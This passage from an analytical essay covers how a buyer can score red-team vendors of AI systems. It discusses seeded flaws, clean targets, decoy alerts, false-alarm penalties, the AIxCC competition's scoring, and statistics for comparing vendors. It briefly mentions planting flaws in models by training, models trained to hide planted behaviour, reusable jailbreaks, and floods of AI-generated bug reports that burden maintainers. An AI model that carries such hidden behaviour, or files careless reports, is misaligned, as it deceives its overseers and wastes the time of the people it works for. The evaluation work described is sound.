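Four clean targets are enough to show that C is much worse than the others, but not to separate A from B with confidence. A raised only one false alarm on them. If false alarms occur independently at a steady rate, A's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 1.4 per target, and B's from 0.9 to 3.9. A clean target may also contain a real flaw that nobody planted, so the adjudicator has to check every finding there instead of assuming it is false.

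Vendors must not be able to recognise the clean targets, or they will report nothing on them. Some challenges in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) asked systems to examine a recent change to a program. According to Zhang and colleagues, the changes that contained a planted bug were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while those without one ranged from 3,200 lines to over a million. A competitor who knew this could have identified the clean challenges by their length. This mattered little in AIxCC, which used the clean challenges to test whether systems could find real, unplanted bugs, but it would ruin a measurement of red-team vendors' false alarms. An organiser that plants flaws by training a model should also train the clean models, on harmless material of a similar kind and quantity.

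Decoys are false reports that the organiser writes and asks the vendor to judge. The organiser knows how many there are, so it can calculate a false-positive rate. Five of the 13 bug alerts in the AIxCC final were decoys. The system from the team 42-b3yond-6ug judged 10 of the 13 alerts correctly, and Shellphish's judged nine. Team Atlanta, which won the competition, designed its system to confirm an alert only if it had found a crash that matched. The system still matched crashes to two of the five decoys, a false-positive rate of 40%. Five decoys give only a rough estimate, because a system that accepts 45% of false alerts would reject all five about 5% of the time.

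A buyer could give each vendor 20 written claims about a target, half of them false decoys, and ask which are real. This would test how well the vendor checks a claim. It wouldn't show whether the vendor takes the same care with its own findings, so decoys can supplement clean targets but can't replace them.

### The free-response curve

Radiologists have the same counting problem, because a breast scan has no definite number of tumour-free spots. They solve it with the free-response study. As *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices* (2025) describes it, each reader marks every suspicious spot on a scan and gives each mark a confidence score. Researchers then plot the share of tumours found against the average number of false marks per image, starting with only the most confident marks and gradually adding less confident ones. *Method and System for Image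 Analysis to Detect Cancer* (2019) counts false marks only on normal images, which correspond to clean targets.

*T-SYNTH* (2025), which introduces a set of artificial breast images, explains why screening researchers often prefer these curves to precision-recall plots. Most scans contain no tumour, and the number of false marks per image more directly shows how much work the system creates for doctors. Both reasons apply to red-teaming, at least for buyers whose systems have few flaws.

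A vendor that files an unrated list of findings gives the organiser only one point on the plot. A is at 75% recall and 0.25 false alarms per clean target, B at 65% and 2, and C at 90% and 12.5. To draw a curve, the organiser needs confidence ratings. Suppose C had rated each finding as high, medium or low confidence, with these results:

| C's findings included | Findings | Seeds found | Severity points (10, 5, 1) | False alarms | False alarms per clean target |
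|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence only | 38 | 28 (70%) | 127 | 8 | 0.5 |
| High and medium | 77 | 34 (85%) | 150 | 40 | 3 |
| All | 200 | 36 (90%) | 152 | 160 | 12.5 |

C looks much better when only its high-confidence findings are counted. They have nearly the same recall as A's report, with only two more false alarms. C searches well and can tell its good findings from its bad ones, but it sends the customer everything. The low-confidence findings add 120 false alarms and only two more seeds.

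*TRUE-Colon* (2026), a paper on detecting growths in the bowel, describes an alternative curve that uses the share of clean images with at least one false mark. This share can't exceed 100%, so the curve is easy to summarise by the area under it. But the share is a poor choice for comparing vendors, because one false alarm on a target counts the same as 20. If B and C both filed at least one false alarm on every clean target, both would score 100%, although C filed six times as many.

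Another way to summarise a curve is to average recall over several false-alarm rates. In *Tumor Detection, Segmentation and Classification Challenge on Automated 3D Breast Ultrasound* (2025), the winning team averaged 0.85 and one of the weaker teams 0.39. Such an average suits a contest with no particular user in mind, but a buyer that can handle one false alarm per system should compare vendors' recall at that rate.

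### Three ways to charge

An F-score combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

The organiser chooses β, and a larger β gives more importance to recall. If there are no unplanted flaws, the formula is equivalent to

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\times\text{found}}{(1+\beta^2)\times\text{found} + \beta^2\times\text{missed} + \text{false alarms}}$$

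so one missed seed counts as much as β² false alarms. With β = 1, the most common choice, a missed flaw is exactly as bad as a false alarm, which few buyers of security testing would accept. With β = 2, it is as bad as four.

Under F₁ with ordinary recall, A scores 0.80, B 0.59 and C 0.33. If recall uses severity weights of 10, 5 and 1, A scores highest when β is below 1.4, B when it is between 1.4 and 3.7, and C when it is above 3.7. F-scores also depend on the number of seeds because precision does. The vendor with 75% recall and six false alarms has an F₁ of 0.79 on 40 seeds but 0.64 on 10.

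Subtraction is simpler. The vendor earns the severity points of the seeds it found and loses a fixed cost *c* for each false alarm:

$$\text{score} = \text{points of seeds found} - c \times \text{false alarms}$$

With weights of 10, 5 and 1, A has 98 points before deductions for false alarms, B has 125 and C has 152. C leads B by 27 points but has 136 more false alarms, so B overtakes C when *c* exceeds 27/136, or about 0.2. B also leads A by 27 points but has 18 more false alarms, so A overtakes B when *c* exceeds 27/18, or 1.5. With equal weights, B never wins, because A found more seeds and filed fewer false alarms.

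The total number of false alarms also depends on how many clean targets the organiser included. With eight clean targets instead of four and the same false-alarm rates, A would overtake B at a penalty of 1.1 instead of 1.5. The organiser therefore has to set the mix of targets and the penalty together, before the test.

AIxCC used a multiplier:

$$\text{multiplier} = 1 - (1-r)^4$$

where *r* is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. If we use precision for *r*, A keeps 99.95% of its points, B keeps 95% and C keeps 59%. The fourth power makes the penalty very lenient towards fairly accurate vendors. A could add nine false alarms to its six and still lose less than 1% of its score.

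| Scoring rule | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F₁, ordinary recall | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.33 | A |
| F₂, severity-weighted recall | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.54 | B |
| Subtraction, 0.1 points per false alarm | 97 | 123 | 136 | C |
| Subtraction, 1 point | 92 | 101 | −8 | B |
| Subtraction, 3 points | 80 | 53 | −328 | A |
| AIxCC's multiplier, severity points | 98 | 119 | 90 | B |

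Any of the three vendors can win, depending on the penalty for false alarms. Subtraction is the best of these rules for most buyers because they can relate its one number, the penalty per false alarm, to hours of work. They can't do this with β or the power of four, which have no such meaning outside the formula.

### How AIxCC scored its final

AIxCC's rules are the most detailed precedent for charging automated bug-finders for their mistakes. Systems could submit proofs (inputs that make the program crash), patches, verdicts on the bug alerts, and bundles, which link submissions that concern the same bug. DARPA set these values:

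| Submission | Points | What counted as inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 2 | The crash did not reproduce |
| Patch | 6 | It failed to apply or build, fixed no known bug, or was surplus |
| Verdict on an alert | 1 | It was wrong, or the team later replaced it |
| Bundle | Up to 7, or a loss of up to 7 | It contained a wrong link or repeated another bundle |

Proofs, patches and verdicts lost value steadily over time, falling to half by the deadline. The organisers calculated the accuracy multiplier for each challenge, applied it to all the points earned on that challenge and added up the results.

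A patch that built correctly but broke one of the program's functions had no effect on accuracy, because in ordinary software development a programmer would see the failed test and try again. Duplicate proofs also had no effect, because the organisers used them to check patches. A patch earned points only if it stopped every known crash for its bug, including those that rival teams had found. Surplus patches did not help check other work and counted as inaccurate.

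The semifinal rules had been harsher. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) counted duplicates as inaccurate and based the multiplier on the number of inaccurate submissions, *n*, instead of their share:

$$\text{multiplier} = \varphi\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\delta - n}{\mu}\right)$$

σ is an S-shaped curve, δ sets how many errors the organisers would tolerate, μ sets how sharply the penalty then grows, and φ makes the multiplier 1 when there are no errors. The stated aim was to deter teams from guessing, or from using the scoring system's replies to learn about the challenges. A penalty based on a count allows a productive team no more errors than any other team, but unlike precision, it doesn't change with the number of seeds.

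Trail of Bits, one of the competitors, warned in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format*, a response to the draft rules, that scoring could penalise correct work. A single memory bug might fit three closely related official categories, and if the organisers accepted only one, they would reject and penalise a valid finding filed under either of the others. A red-team test should likewise not count a real flaw as a false alarm just because the vendor chose the wrong category.

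Zhang and colleagues give the final scores:

| Team | Proofs | Patches | Verdicts | Bundles | Final score | Lost to inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | 0.4 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | 0.6 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | 16.3 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | 13.5 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | 0.1 |
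| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 1.1 |

A 16.3-point penalty moved Theori from second place to third, behind Trail of Bits, and reduced its prize from $3 million to $1.5 million. Without penalties, Theori would have had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits 220.0. The penalty probably came mainly from Theori's patches, only 32% of which were accurate. Most of the inaccurate patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, perhaps because the system wrote several patches at once without checking for duplicates. Five of the seven teams lost about one point or less to penalties.

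AIxCC's rules apply a separate multiplier to each challenge, so a team's mistakes have no effect on challenges where it earns no points. Under these rules, vendor C's 50 false alarms on clean targets would not have lowered its score. A vendor test that uses a multiplier should therefore calculate it once, over all the targets.

### When a vendor should report a doubtful finding

A penalty changes what vendors report. Suppose a vendor thinks a finding has probability *p* of being real. If it is real, the vendor earns *w* points, and if not, it loses *c*. Reporting pays on average when *pw* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, when

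$$p > \frac{c}{c+w}$$

This assumes that the vendor hasn't already reported the flaw, and that a real flaw earns its points whether or not someone planted it. With severity weights of 10, 5 and 1, the vendor should report a finding if its chance of being real is above these levels:

| Cost of a false alarm | Critical | High | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 2% | 4% | 17% |
| 1 point | 9% | 17% | 50% |
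| 1.5 points | 13% | 23% | 60% |

These levels are sensible because a buyer would want to hear about a critical flaw that has a one-in-ten chance of being real, but not about a moderate one with the same chance.

If false alarms carry no penalty, the vendor should report everything. People reporting bugs to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were in roughly this position. Its bug bounty paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each. An invalid report lowered the sender's reputation on the bounty platform, but the sender could open a new account the next week, as curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, points out in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). He also discusses a submission fee that curl would refund for proper reports, though he thinks it rather hostile for an open project. By the formula above, a $60 fee would make reports unprofitable to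 send if they had less than about a 5% chance of being genuine. Red-team vendors can't change their names so easily, so a penalty should work better on them.

AIxCC's multiplier creates stranger incentives, because how much one more false alarm lowers a vendor's score depends on the vendor's record. Given their results so far, A should report a possible moderate flaw if it is at least 3% likely to be real, B if it is at least 27% likely, and C if it is at least 15% likely. C's threshold is lower than B's even though C has by far the worst precision. Subtracting points for each false alarm sets the same threshold for every vendor.

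Several AIxCC teams held back doubtful work. Three built systems that could patch a bug without first proving it existed. Theori's system held such patches for at least 45 minutes, Fuzzing Brain's until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse's until 30 minutes before the deadline. Trail of Bits' system ruled on a bug alert only if it had a matching crash. It submitted just one verdict, although it also stopped working partway through the final. 42-b3yond-6ug instead let a language model judge the alerts. The team got three of its 13 verdicts wrong, but it earned more points for verdicts than any other team and lost only 0.3 points to inaccuracy overall. With a penalty this mild, caution probably lost some teams more points than mistakes would have.

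### Making room for uncertain leads

The main objection to penalties is that they discourage testers from reporting useful leads. A tester may notice that an assistant behaves oddly when a user mentions a lawsuit, but run out of time before finding out why. If a false alarm loses the vendor 1 point, a moderate flaw with a 30% chance of being real isn't worth reporting. Yet the buyer's engineers, who can read the system's code, might settle the question in ten minutes.

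Confidence ratings solve much of this problem. The vendor reports everything, but the organiser scores only findings above a confidence level set before the test. With a charge of 1 point per false alarm, C's full report scores −8. Its high-confidence findings score 127 − 8, or 119, which is more than B's 101. The buyer can still look through the rest of C's list.

A more precise version asks for a probability, *q*, for each finding. For a finding worth one point, a vendor earns 2*q* − *q*² if it is real and loses *q*² if it isn't. If the true chance is *p*, the average result is

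$$p(2q-q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2$$

This is largest when *q* equals *p*, so the vendor does best by stating its true confidence. A false alarm loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. However, the rule doesn't protect the buyer's time, because an honest vendor can expect to gain at least a little from every lead, however weak. The organiser should therefore also deduct a small fixed amount per finding to discourage very long reports.

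The other remedy is a separate, unscored list of leads. AIxCC similarly included some unscored challenges for research outside the competition. These came without the test code that systems normally used to reach the program. A vendor test could allow, say, ten leads per target, each no longer than a paragraph. Leads should not affect the score, even if one turns out to describe a seed. If they could earn points without risk, vendors would move every doubtful finding to that list to avoid the penalty for false alarms.

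### What a false alarm costs

The charge for a false alarm should start from the hours someone spends checking the finding before rejecting it. Stenberg wrote in July 2025 that each report to curl occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Only about 5% of that year's reports had proved genuine. At that rate, the team spent at least 28 hours checking 19 invalid reports for each genuine one.

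Wrong reports also delay correct ones. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes how AI-generated reports obscured a genuine flaw in Apple's software. Google froze its bug bounty for open-source software, and *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) links the freeze to a flood of poorly researched AI reports. Maintainers of large projects named burnout as their top concern in a Linux Foundation survey, according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

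The burden is changing, though. Ellis (2026) argues in *Needle problem?* that AI has increased both good and bad reports tenfold. At curl, which closed its bug bounty at the start of February 2026, worthless reports had almost disappeared by spring. The share of reports that described a confirmed vulnerability had recovered to 15 or 16% by April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). AI models also improved over those months, so ending the payments may not have caused the improvement. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes.

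Plausible reports can take longer to reject than obvious nonsense. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) gives examples from QEMU, a program that emulates computers. One person filed 120 seemingly valid issues within minutes. Another report used nearly 4,000 words and its own test program to show that QEMU shuts down if someone corrupts the data it receives while moving a virtual machine. Deciding whether that matters would probably take a specialist. Organisers can reduce the time this takes by limiting the length of findings and requiring each to include an attack that they can rerun automatically.

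The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as a flaw. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs with no real security risk. Three more weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong, since its suggested fix would have created the weakness it described. The scanner's precision was therefore 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any genuine bug does. An organiser should decide which findings count before the test. One reasonable rule is to give no credit for an ordinary bug and to deduct fewer points for it than for a false alarm, but still deduct some because somebody has to read the report.

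An especially misleading report may deserve a larger penalty. *Performance assessment in non-quantitative PT* (Mancin, 2023) describes a laboratory scheme that gives 2 points for a correct result, 1 for a partly correct one, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a grossly misleading one. The equivalent in red-teaming is a false alarm that the vendor rates as critical, because the buyer may stop other work to deal with it.

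To turn hours into points, the buyer also has to decide what a point is worth:

$$c = \frac{\text{hours per false alarm} \times \text{cost per hour}}{\text{value of one point}}$$

Suppose a moderate flaw, worth one point, would cost the buyer $4,000 if nobody found it, and an engineer costs $100 an hour. If a false alarm takes two hours to check, *c* is 0.05 and C wins. Checking all 160 of its false alarms costs $32,000, but it gained 27 more points than B for the flaws it found, which are worth $108,000. At 12 hours per false alarm, the top of Stenberg's range, *c* is 0.3 and B wins. A wins only if each false alarm takes more than 60 hours.

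This calculation assumes that the buyer has time to check every finding. At two hours each, C's 200 findings would take one engineer ten weeks, and a small company may have only two weeks available. In those 80 hours, the engineer could check 40 findings. That covers A's whole report, worth 98 points. A random 40 of B's 52 findings would yield about 96 points on average, and a random 40 of C's would yield only 30. But if C had ranked its findings by confidence, the engineer could check the 38 high-confidence ones and two others, for about 128 points. A buyer with a fixed number of hours should therefore tell vendors the number, ask them to rank their findings, and score only those it would have time to check.

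## Crediting real flaws that nobody planted

In the three-vendor test, ten of the 200 findings that matched no planted flaw were real flaws: 4 of A's 10, 2 of B's 26 and 4 of C's 164. If the organiser counted every unmatched finding as a false alarm without checking it, the false-alarm count of A, the most careful vendor, would rise by the largest proportion, and the buyer would never learn of the ten real flaws.

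### Investigating an unmatched finding

The organiser first reruns the attack, using the same threshold as for a match. A failed rerun does not always mean the vendor was wrong. In the AIxCC final, one planted bug crashed its program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default. But competing systems that checked their own inputs only once threw away valid ones, according to Zhang and colleagues.

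If the attack works, the organiser tries it on the system as it was before the flaw was planted. If the flaw was planted by training, it also helps to try the attack on a third version, a clean model that had a similar amount of harmless training.

| Original model | Clean model with harmless training | Seeded model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack works | Attack works | Attack works | A genuine unplanted flaw |
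| Attack fails | Attack works | Attack works | A side effect of extra training in general |
| Attack fails | Attack fails | Attack works | A side effect of the seed, or a variant of it |

Planting a flaw risks side effects because it can change much more than the flaw itself. For one AIxCC task, the organisers added a whole new protocol handler to curl, according to Stenberg's *AIxCC curl details* (2025). The four changes that planted flaws in curl were 657 to 1,252 lines long. An accidental bug in those lines would exist in the competition's copy but not in the curl that people use. Similarly, a model that has learned to give addresses to someone claiming to be a fraud investigator may also become more likely to give out passwords.

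A vendor can't tell a side effect of the planting from any other flaw, so reporting one should not count as a false alarm. It shouldn't earn credit either, because the flaw will disappear with the test system. A flaw that is only a variant of the planted one still counts as a match.

The next step is to decide whether the behaviour is a security flaw and how severe it is. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future* (2026), gives the example of Apache POI, a library for reading Office documents. Its maintainers tell users in the threat model to "Expect any type of Exception when processing documents", so they don't regard a document that triggers an exception as a vulnerability. A buyer needs a similar statement for its AI systems and should give it to vendors before the test. It could say, for instance, whether the buyer minds if the assistant reveals its own instructions. Two people who don't know which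 vendor filed the finding can then grade it on the scale they used for the planted flaws.

Finally, the organiser tells whoever can fix the flaw. That may be the buyer's engineers, the developer of the underlying model or the maintainers of a shared library. If the target is a copy of a live system, this can't wait until the grades are ready.

After the AIxCC final, the security firm Ada Logics reproduced every reported issue before anyone contacted the maintainers, to avoid adding to the poor reports maintainers already receive. Some projects fixed the bugs before the reports arrived. Woeste thinks this happened because the competing teams had already given their test code to the projects, and it found the same bugs again.

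### What AIxCC found

DARPA had offered points for real flaws, and every finalist found at least one. Zhang and colleagues write that eight challenges had no planted bug, although their detailed table shows twelve. Only two of the 25 unplanted flaws they list came from those challenges. Another 13 were in two Java programs, PDFBox and POI. A slightly different choice of programs could have halved the total.

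The published totals differ. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) announced 18 real flaws in August 2025, six in C programs and 12 in Java. Zhang and colleagues count 25 distinct flaws, ten in C and 15 in Java. Woeste reports 27 issues, all of which Ada Logics reproduced.

None of these accounts explains how its total relates to the others, but the totals probably differ for several reasons. DARPA's count was early. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney noted on his slides that more information would follow once disclosure was complete. Woeste's 27 are candidate issues, some of which turned out not to be security concerns. The rules for merging duplicates may also have differed. Zhang and colleagues list three integer overflows in one program, shadowsocks-libev, as separate flaws, but another adjudicator might find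 that they share a cause and count them as one.

DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, then corrected the number to 63 after a review. The competitors had found 54 of them, so the correction raised their combined recall from 77% to 86% without anyone finding another flaw.

A buyer can't leave vendors' scores open for months while such questions are settled. It should set a date after which new rulings no longer affect the scores, and count any finding still under investigation on that date as neither a real flaw nor a false alarm.

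### Four ways to credit a real flaw

Suppose the three vendors earn severity points of 10, 5 and 1 for the seeds they find and lose 1 point for each false alarm. The treatment of unplanted flaws can then decide whether A or B comes first:

| Treatment of unplanted flaws | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as false alarms | 88 | 99 | −12 |
| Exempt from penalty | 92 | 101 | −8 |
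| Bonus of 5 points each | 112 | 111 | 12 |
| Bonus of 5 points each, up to 10 points | 102 | 111 | 2 |

**Exempting the finding** means that a vendor neither earns nor loses points for reporting a real flaw that nobody planted. No vendor gains from finding one by luck, and the organiser doesn't need to know how many exist. But vendors also have no reason to look for these flaws, and a vendor that learns what planted flaws tend to look like might drop a promising lead because it doesn't look planted.

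**A bonus** gives vendors that reason, but it also makes the score depend partly on luck. A found two more unplanted flaws than B, so a bonus of more than 4.5 points per flaw would put A first. But if there were six such flaws and two equally good vendors each had a 50% chance of finding each one, their counts would differ by two or more about 39% of the time. Even Lacrosse, which finished far behind the other AIxCC finalists, found a real flaw.

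A cap limits how much a vendor can gain from luck or from arriving with a ready-made jailbreak for a popular model. If all 12 targets use that model, the jailbreak should count as one flaw.

**A separate column** shows the buyer how many unplanted flaws each vendor found, and how severe they were, without changing the score. Carney's slides gave separate totals for planted and real flaws, and included badges for Team Atlanta for finding the most real flaws and for Theori for finding the most in Java. But a difference between 4 and 2 in this column is weak evidence of skill.

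**Adding the flaw to the answer key** treats it like a planted one, which lowers the recall of every vendor that missed it. Suppose A and C found three of the same unplanted flaws, and each found one that the other missed. B found two, one that A also found and one that nobody else did. These six distinct flaws expand the answer key from 40 entries to 46. A's recall becomes 34/46 (74%), B's 28/46 (61%) and C's 40/46 (87%).

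This makes each vendor's recall depend on who else took part, even though it looks even-handed. If B had stayed out, the key would have had 45 entries, and A's recall would have been 76% instead of 74%. The new entries also include only flaws that at least one vendor found, so a flaw that they all missed lowers no vendor's recall.

Adding real flaws before the test avoids both problems. The AIxCC organisers did this with a few real bugs they had found while preparing the challenges or taken from unreported fuzzing results. A buyer could do the same with flaws its engineers have found but not yet fixed, if it is safe to leave them unfixed until the test ends.

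For most tests, the best combination is an exemption and a separate column. A bonus makes sense when the targets are copies of systems the buyer uses, because finding an unplanted flaw then helps the buyer even if the vendor found it partly by luck. The bonus should still have a cap.

### Estimating the total from the seeds

The organiser may also want to know how many unplanted flaws there are altogether, including those that every vendor missed. Mills's error seeding gives a simple estimate. A found 30 of the 40 seeds, or 75%. If it also found 75% of the unplanted flaws, then its four finds are three-quarters of the total, and the total is 4/0.75, or 5.3. In general:

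$$\text{estimated unplanted flaws} = \text{unplanted flaws found} \times \frac{\text{seeds planted}}{\text{seeds found}}$$

| | Unplanted flaws found | Seeds found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 4 | 30 of 40 | 5.3 |
| Vendor B | 2 | 26 of 40 | 3.1 |
| Vendor C | 4 | 36 of 40 | 4.4 |

All three vendors tested the same systems and found six unplanted flaws between them, so the true total is at least six and every estimate in the table is too low. With so few finds, this could be chance, but it would also happen if unplanted flaws were harder to find than planted ones.

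The formula works only if unplanted flaws and seeds are equally easy to find. If A were only half as good at finding unplanted flaws as at finding seeds, its four finds would imply a total of 10.7. If unplanted flaws were easier to find than seeds, the formula would overestimate the total.

AIxCC allows a rough check of Mills's formula. One finalist says on its website, FuzzingBrain, that it found 28 vulnerabilities, six of them unplanted. The other 22 were among the 63 planted ones, so the formula estimates 6 × 63/22, or about 17 real flaws. The seven teams together found 18 real flaws by DARPA's count and 25 by Zhang and colleagues', and there were probably others that nobody found.

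Six finds are too few to rule out bad luck, but there is good reason to expect an underestimate. An ordinary fuzzer could find many of the planted bugs. Most natural bugs this easy to find were probably already gone, because many of the programs were in OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

In AI systems the estimate could be too low or too high. A buyer's engineers may already have fixed the obvious flaws, which would make the remaining ones harder to find than the seeds and the estimate too low. The estimate would be too high if the seeds were much harder to find than a common jailbreak, which may happen when an organiser trains a model to hide its planted behaviour, as Sheshadri and colleagues did.

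Seeds can also keep a vendor from finding other flaws. In one part of PDFBox, a planted bug that made the program time out repeatedly stopped the search before it reached two deeper planted bugs. An easy seed could hide a natural flaw in the same way, which would lower the number of unplanted finds and therefore the estimate. To limit this, the organiser can spread seeds across different parts of a target. Clean targets also help because they have no seeds to distract the vendor, though the formula assumes that the vendor is as good at finding flaws in them as in seeded targets.

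### Estimating the total from the overlap between vendors

Capture–recapture doesn't use the seeds. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish.

Here the first vendor's finds are the marked fish. C found four unplanted flaws, and A had found three of them. This suggests that A finds about three-quarters of all unplanted flaws, so the total is again 4/0.75, or 5.3. If the two vendors found *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws, and *m* of these were the same, the formula is

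$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{4 \times 4}{3} = 5.3$$

A and B, which shared one flaw, give 4 × 2/1, or 8.

The method no longer requires planted and natural flaws to be alike, but it does require the two vendors' finds to be independent. Whether A found a flaw must not change the probability that C found it too. This assumption usually fails because both vendors tend to find the easier flaws.

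Suppose there are ten unplanted flaws. Each vendor has a 90% chance of finding each of the four easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the six hard ones. On average, each vendor finds 4 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.1, or 4.2 flaws, and both vendors find the same 4 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.01, or 3.3. The formula gives 4.2²/3.3, or 5.3, although the true total is ten. The results for A and C are therefore what one would expect if nearly half of the flaws were still undiscovered.

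Vendors that use the same tools make the estimate of the total number of flaws too low, because they find and miss the same things. The estimate is too high when vendors specialise. If A mostly attacked the chat window and C mostly attacked the assistant's tools, they would find few of the same flaws even if the total were small.

With numbers this small, a single ruling can also change the estimate a lot. If the adjudicator decided that one of the three flaws shared by A and C was really two different flaws, they would share only two, and their estimate would rise from 5.3 to 8. If they shared only one, it would be 16. The organiser should therefore settle duplicates by root cause before making any estimates.

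### Pooling every vendor's finds

The organiser can also use the six distinct flaws as they are and calculate the share each vendor found. A and C each found four (67%), and B found two (33%). Researchers who evaluate search engines do something similar when a collection has too many documents for anyone to read. They pool the top results from several engines and have people judge only those.

This pooled recall is never lower than a vendor's true recall, because the pool leaves out the flaws that every vendor missed. If ten flaws exist, true recall is 40% for A and C and 20% for B. Pooling keeps the vendors in the same order, since each vendor's finds are divided by the same total, but it makes all three look more thorough than they are. The problem is worst with few vendors. If A had taken the test alone, its pooled recall would have been 100%.

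We can also apply Mills's formula to the pool. C alone found 36 seeds, so the three vendors together found between 36 and 40. The formula then gives an estimate of between 6 and 6.7 unplanted flaws, which still depends on the unplanted flaws being as easy to find as the seeds.

The buyer can safely conclude that its systems contained at least six unplanted flaws, and should plan for possibly ten or more. None of the higher estimates is reliable enough to use in a vendor's score. Dividing a vendor's unplanted finds by its own Mills estimate would also add no information, because the result is just the vendor's recall on the seeds (for A, 4/5.3, or 75%).

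## How many planted flaws it takes to tell vendors apart

Vendor A found 30 of the 40 planted flaws. If the buyer had planted 40 other flaws of the same kinds, A might have found 26 or 34. Before using such a count to choose a vendor, the buyer needs to know how much of it could be luck.

### One vendor's margin of error

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on the exact items in a test from performance on the wider population of similar items. A buyer nearly always wants to know the second, because the real system won't contain the planted flaws. The 40 planted flaws are therefore a sample, and the score needs a confidence interval.

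For a share *p* of *n* seeds, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the seeds are independent, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the vendor's true recall.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, all 40 seeds | 75% | 65% | 90% |
| 95% interval | 60–86% | 50–78% | 77–96% |
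| Recall, 8 critical seeds | 50% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 95% interval | 22–78% | 53–98% | 68–100% |

Many people learn a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Because C found all eight critical seeds, this formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations of AI models. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones remained reliable at every size tested.

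C's perfect record on critical flaws is weaker evidence than it looks. A vendor that misses 31% of such flaws would find all eight about 5% of the time, since 0.69⁸ is 0.05. To show with 95% confidence that a vendor finds at least 90% of critical flaws, the buyer would need to plant 29 of them and the vendor would need to find them all.

### Comparing two vendors on the same seeds

The intervals for A and B overlap, but that does not settle whether A is better. Both vendors faced the same seeds, so the buyer can compare them seed by seed:

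| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 20 | 10 |
| A missed it | 6 | 4 |

McNemar's exact test uses only the discordant seeds, the 16 that one vendor found and the other missed. The other 24 say nothing about which vendor is better. If A and B were equally good, each discordant seed would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of at least 10 heads in 16 tosses is 14,893/65,536, or 23%. Since B could just as easily have had the lucky streak, we double it:

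$$p = 2\sum_{k=10}^{16}\binom{16}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{16} = 0.45$$

Two equally good vendors would produce a split at least this uneven 45% of the time. By convention, a difference is significant if *p* is below 0.05, which would have required a split of at least 13 to 3.

With fewer than six discordant seeds, the exact test can't reach significance. Five seeds that all favor one vendor give *p* = 0.06, and six give 0.03. On the critical seeds, B found 7 and A found 4, so the discordant seeds split 3 to 0 or 4 to 1 in B's favor. Either way, *p* is at least 0.25, even though B's recall is 37.5 points higher.

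The organiser has to keep each vendor's result for each seed, because the test can't be run from the totals alone. C found six more seeds than A. If C found everything A did, the split is 6 to 0 and *p* is 0.03. If A found all four seeds that C missed, the split is 10 to 4 and *p* is 0.18.

The exact test is cautious. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) prefer a "mid-*p*" version, which counts half the probability of the observed split. Arawjo (2026) also recommends it in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, after simulating many methods on tests with fewer than 100 items. Here the mid-*p* version gives 0.33, which leads to the same conclusion.

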